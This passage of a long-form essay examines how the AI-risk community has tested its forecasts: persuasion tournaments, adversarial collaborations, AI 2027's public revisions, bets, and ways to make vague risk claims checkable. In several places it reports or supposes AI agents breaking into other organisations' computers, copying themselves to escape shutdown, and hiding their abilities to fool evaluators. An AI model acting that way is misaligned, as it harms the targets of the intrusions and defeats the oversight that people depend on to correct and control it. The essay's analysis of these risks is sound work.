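Critics say the early framing wasted time and put off people who could have helped. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". The distrust was mutual. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were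 too busy.

Isolation caused practical problems. Some language researchers complained, in print or to *Transformer*'s writer, that newcomers to interpretability kept rediscovering existing methods. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on 17 interviews in which experts were asked about the field's past mistakes. They reached no consensus, but common answers were that the field relied too much on theoretical argument and had too little contact with outsiders.

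The number of years the field lost is harder to estimate. Three years passed between MIRI's turn to mathematics and *Concrete Problems*, but MIRI had only a handful of researchers then, so their time was a small part of what the wider field could have done. The loss was much greater if the subject's strange reputation kept hundreds of academics away, but nobody knows how many would have come. In 2010 most AI researchers thought human-level machines were too distant to worry about, and a more respectable messenger might not have changed their minds.

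The early community may also have hastened the danger it warned about. The founders of DeepMind met Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Summit. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI and with playing an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Faster chips and larger data sets would have made neural networks valuable even without the community's ideas, so Émile Torres, the former transhumanist, went too far in arguing in the interview with Hendrix that almost nobody would now be talking about AGI without them. Still, if the warnings brought AGI forward by even a year or two, they left less time for the research Yudkowsky wanted.

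Supporters reply that somebody had to start early. *evalu's Shortform*, on LessWrong, argues that the first members did a great service by tying AI safety to careful reasoning, since the cause could easily have attracted panicked people who followed whatever ideas spread best. Nobody can test this, and careful reasoning didn't prevent the overconfident forecasts of the early years.

There is better evidence that the community trained people who later proved useful. Paul Christiano took part in its debates years before he led the backflip experiment. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project for testing advanced models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR already had staff who could investigate what the agents had done and why. Without the old mailing lists, companies would surely still have noticed the break-in, just as Randløv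 and Alstrøm noticed their cyclist going in circles, but they might have treated it as an ordinary security failure, and fewer outsiders could have checked their explanation.

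## Tested ways to keep expectations answerable to evidence

Epistemic hygiene means the habits and institutions that help a community notice and correct its errors. People who worry about AI have tried an unusual number of them, including forecasting tournaments, structured arguments with opponents, published revisions and bets. Such a practice can look rigorous without changing anyone's beliefs, so it needs testing, as a medical treatment does.

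### Paying people to persuade each other

People who mostly talk to those who agree with them can share a mistake for years without hearing a good objection. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to correct this with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together two groups who disagreed: superforecasters and specialists in the risks being forecast. From June to October 2022, the 169 participants forecast the chances of disasters involving AI, nuclear weapons and disease. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to pay the winners, so the organisers offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and accurately predicting what other participants would forecast.

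The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds. The median specialist gave human extinction a 6% chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists gave extinction caused by AI a 3% chance, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The contest made it hard for participants to persuade each other. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for most replies. 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists probably weren't typical of their fields, since 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup.

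Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern could also arise without this bias, because someone who thinks the danger begins with superintelligence should expect fairly ordinary years until then.

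The way the organisers asked for a number also affected the estimates. In a related survey, members of the public who answered in odds ("1 in 1,000") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. The effect is probably weaker among experienced forecasters, but nobody knows by how much.

The organisers have since scored 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows some of the results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

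| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Average probability given to what happened on four tests of AI | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

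Specialists expected faster progress in AI and climate technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

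The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust by checking who did well on short-range ones. They found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy so far and their estimate of the risk by 2100. A real link could be too weak to show up in 38 questions, many about slow-moving subjects. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

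### Looking for a question that would change minds

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the two sides just hadn't talked enough. The institute responded with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents first show that they understand each other and then agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes eight weeks of work by 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it.

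At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median worried participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

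The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 might change people's estimates of the risk. A good crux has an uncertain answer that would change those estimates a lot. Suppose Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, which would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must expect to lower her estimate to 15.7% if this doesn't happen, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

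One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would shrink a typical gap between a sceptic and a worried participant by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The effect is small partly because someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, so no question could look very important to them beforehand.

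Progress in mathematics was a poor crux because both groups said in advance that it would barely affect their estimates of catastrophe. The median sceptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median worried participant gave it only 10%. AI has since solved hundreds of these problems, but by both groups' standards this is weak evidence for or against extinction.

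Much of the dispute was about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the worried group estimated a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics were therefore much less relaxed about AI than their 0.12% estimate would lead a reader to think.

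The study had 22 participants, chosen partly because they disagreed and could discuss it politely, so it can't show how people usually respond to such debates. It shows that eight weeks of careful argument can fail to resolve a disagreement. It also produced a list of questions, with dates, on which either side could be proved wrong.

### Revising in public

Forecasters can also publish a detailed prediction, grade it, and explain every change. This is meant to catch vagueness and the quiet moving of dates. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company and then improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. In one ending the companies race on, and in the other they slow down. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they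 had accepted a trade-off, since each added detail makes a story less likely to come true but gives readers something specific to check.

The title of *AI 2027* caused trouble because it gave the writers' mode, the single most likely year, while their medians were later. A person might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, says in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that his median had already moved to 2028 before publication, when it was too late to rewrite everything. Newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median and so overstated how far the forecast had moved. The forecasters complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but admitted that they hadn't displayed the old medians very prominently.

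Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had predicted a best score of 85% on a programming test in mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. By August their estimate matched the 70 to 90% that Todd reports, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also listed some clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects, and a survey showed no rise in public attention to AI. The two grades aren't fully comparable because the August one left out some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores.

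Their dates moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using to program, was late 2029. In April he moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes these changes mainly to faster progress on METR's tests and an impressive new model.

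The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also reported how badly their own model had failed, which few forecasters do: even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's figures.

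The original model had serious faults. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a blogger called titotal, objected among other things to the assumption that each doubling of AI's time horizon might take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then infinitely many doublings fit into five years. If programming requires 15 doublings, AI reaches that level in 48 months. If the starting horizon had been a thousand times shorter, AI would need ten more doublings, but these would add only eight months. It is strange for a forecast of AI's future capability to depend so little on its current capability. The forecasters also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error.

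Lifland hadn't fully trusted the model either. Its estimate for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he said 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. A critic can therefore be right about a model even if the forecast turns out fairly well.

In 2021, Ned Augenblick, who ran the experiment with Harold Camping's followers, and the economist Matthew Rabin published a test that can help show whether such frequent revisions reflect openness to evidence or just nervousness. It adds up the squared changes in someone's successive probabilities for one fixed event. If the person follows Bayes' rule, the total should average no more than p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability. The limit is 0.25 for a forecaster who starts at 50%, but one who then moves to 30%, 60%, 40% and 80% has a total of 0.33. One such case could be chance, but many would suggest overreaction. Nobody seems to have applied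 this test to the *AI 2027* group, though its regular updates would make it possible.

Since August the group has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which makes its forecasts harder to score. The condition is reasonable for people who are also campaigning for a slowdown, because otherwise their success would count as a forecasting error. But if AI arrives late, they and their critics may disagree over whether anyone deliberately slowed it down.

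### Bets and their limits

Bets are meant to expose people who claim more confidence than they have. Someone who claims to be 90% sure should be happy to risk $5 to win $1, and refusing suggests they are less sure than they say. Robin Hanson recommended bets to futurists in the 1990s for this reason, and the *AI 2027* website has a page for bets and bounties.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists at the start of 2030. If either could otherwise have earned 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129 by then, so the bet made financial sense for Yudkowsky only if he thought the chance of extinction was above about 35%.

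This design works, but it resembles a loan, and few people would lend a large sum to somebody who expects the world to end. With a small sum, the publicity may matter more to both sides than the money. A single bet also proves little. The economist Julian Simon won his 1980 bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would become cheaper over ten years, but Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods of the twentieth century. No trial seems to have tested whether futurists who bet become more accurate than those who don't.

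### Whose judgement to borrow

The deference cascades that Ben Garfinkel feared can make a belief look much better supported than it is. Suppose a competent person who examines a claim independently is twice as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. If ten such people examine a claim and all accept it, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 2^10, or 1,024. If one person examined it and the other nine copied that person, the odds should only double, although a newcomer would still meet ten believers.

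The adversarial collaboration found that both camps gave weight to other people's opinions. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds. For the worried, one of the best was whether respected alignment researchers would. The median worried participant's estimate would drop to 6% if those researchers changed their minds and rise above 30% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants expected their peers to respond to real news. That is sensible as long as some of those peers respond to the news directly rather than to each other's opinions.

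The *AI 2027* forecasters also borrow opinions from others, but they say so. In August, Kokotajlo used a slower estimate of how fast AI's help to programmers was growing than the data suggested to him, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. In April, the group gave a little weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research soon. Readers can discount a borrowed opinion if they know it is borrowed, but this gets harder as opinions are passed on. Nine days after the November revision, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Someone who read both might count them as two separate warnings, even if both depended largely on METR's work at one company.

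One defence is to judge people by their track record, as Garfinkel tried to do when auditing Yudkowsky. A record shows whether the claims someone makes with 90% confidence come true about 90% of the time, which is hard to tell from how well they write. It is most useful to outsiders who can't assess the arguments themselves.

The usual objection to this is that an argument doesn't become worse because its author was wrong about nanotechnology. That is correct, and anyone able to examine the argument should do that first. But a long argument about the future can go wrong in many places, and a reader who finds no mistake may have missed one. In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one commenter pointed out that philosophy is full of arguments that convince their supporters and nobody else. The commenter thought the failure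 to persuade a group of proven forecasters was a very bad sign for the case for AI risk.

The tournament weakens that conclusion, because the proven forecasters badly underestimated AI, and accuracy on its early questions didn't predict participants' views on long-term risk. Another commenter noted that three forecasters or groups with outstanding recent records put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does, but three hand-picked examples don't settle the question either. For now, track records are a good guide for judging predictions about next year's AI, but they don't help much with predictions about extinction.

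### Who gains from which forecast

Opinions adopted from others are harder to judge when the source has money at stake. A company that says AGI is close can attract investors and staff. By February 2026, Anthropic's programming tool alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, some of Anthropic's statements about that date sounded like a probability above 50%, while others were less clear. If a company never gives a number, it can raise money from people who take its statements as confident predictions and later say it meant something more cautious.

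Forecasts that go against the speaker's interest deserve much more attention than forecasts that serve it. Suppose a company that benefits from announcing that AGI is near would do so with 90% probability if its private evidence supported the claim, and with 60% probability if it didn't. The announcement should raise a listener's odds that the evidence supports the claim by only half (0.9 ÷ 0.6). If the company made no announcement, those odds should fall to a quarter of their previous level (0.1 ÷ 0.4).

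Funders and critics have interests as well. Open Philanthropy had spent heavily on AI safety, which looks wiser if the risk is large. It also paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended participants for the worried side, but the institute still published the finding that the sceptics were unconvinced. People who warn of extinction gain importance if they are right, as the commenter on philosophy also pointed out, while a superforecaster could raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% with little to lose.

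That comparison is a bit too kind to sceptics. Some have built an audience by calling AI overhyped, and superforecasters have a reputation for resisting excitement. Companies whose products might face regulation also benefit when people think the risks are remote. Everyone's motives are mixed, so it makes sense to ask all of them for dates and numbers.

### Sceptics under the same rules

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Like many promises of AGI, the title gives no date and no measure, and a claim can't be proved wrong unless some achievement would count against it. AI's later results in mathematics and programming seem to refute the title, but a defender can answer that the wall was always about reliability or real understanding. Philip Tetlock heard similar replies from the experts whose forecasts he studied.

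Some sceptics have made testable predictions or publicly corrected their mistakes. In December 2024, Marcus publicly bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI wouldn't manage most of a list of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people for expecting AGI before 2030 based on a line on a graph. Its author later added a note at the top, dated 2026, saying "It looks like I was wrong!" This is a good way to correct a post because new readers see the correction before the argument.

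Redwood Research also gave sceptics of Anthropic's date a way to test it by restating the company's forecast in checkable terms. Redwood expected events to have clearly falsified that forecast by the middle of 2027. Its own forecast was that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a company's own engineer a full working day. METR's later 27-hour result is much longer than a working day, but it was not measured on a company's ordinary work.

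In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that a sceptic can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think human-level AI is far away, because they doubt that the tests measure the right thing. This position is respectable if the sceptic names a better measure in advance, such as the share of paid work that AI completes without supervision. If they name a new measure only after AI does well on each test, they are revising their standard the way Leland Jensen revised his dates.

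### Rewriting a vague claim

The claim "AI may soon escape human control, with catastrophic results" is almost impossible to disprove, because "may", "soon", "escape" and "catastrophic" can all be reinterpreted. Someone who believes it could first assign a probability to the outcome they fear most, such as a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They could then choose earlier events that should change this probability, and write down by how much.

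To be useful as evidence, an event must be of a kind that has not happened already. OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' computers, so another break-in would be weak evidence. The probabilities below are invented, and each statement has a deadline of 31 December 2028.

| Statement | Chance that it happens | Extinction estimate if it does | Extinction estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
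| An outside evaluator reports that an AI, without human help in a test, copied itself to new computers, paid for them, and kept running for a week while people tried to stop it | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| A developer or government confirms that an AI did this outside any test, without permission, for at least 30 days | 10% | 38% | 18% |
| An outside evaluator with full access to a leading company's best model reports that it can confidently rule out severe hidden misalignment | 15% | 8% | 22% |

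In each row, the two estimates average to 20% when weighted by their chances, as Alice's did. In the first row, half of 26% plus half of 14% is 20%. This person's confidence would fall after no successful test by the deadline, no confirmed escape, or a convincing safety report. The rows shouldn't simply be added together, because the events are related. An AI that escapes in real life could probably also escape in a test.

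The forecaster should name a judge now and say what happens to the forecast if evaluators lose access to the models, and whether a legal halt to AI development would cancel it. At the deadline, anyone can score each of the three probabilities with the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better, so a 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the escape never happens and 0.81 if it does. A sceptic can fill in the same table, and the two can see where they differ before either has a failed forecast to explain.

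The rewriting leaves out some of the original worry. An AI that deliberately hid its abilities would fail the first test, and the failure would wrongly reassure people. The danger might also come in a way nobody listed, such as people slowly handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. The jump from 2028 to 2100 is still open to argument, because the person chose the 26% and the 14% by judgement, and a good Brier score in 2028 wouldn't show that those numbers were right. Two people could also agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether to build the machine, because they might differ on how much risk is worth accepting for new medicines or greater wealth.
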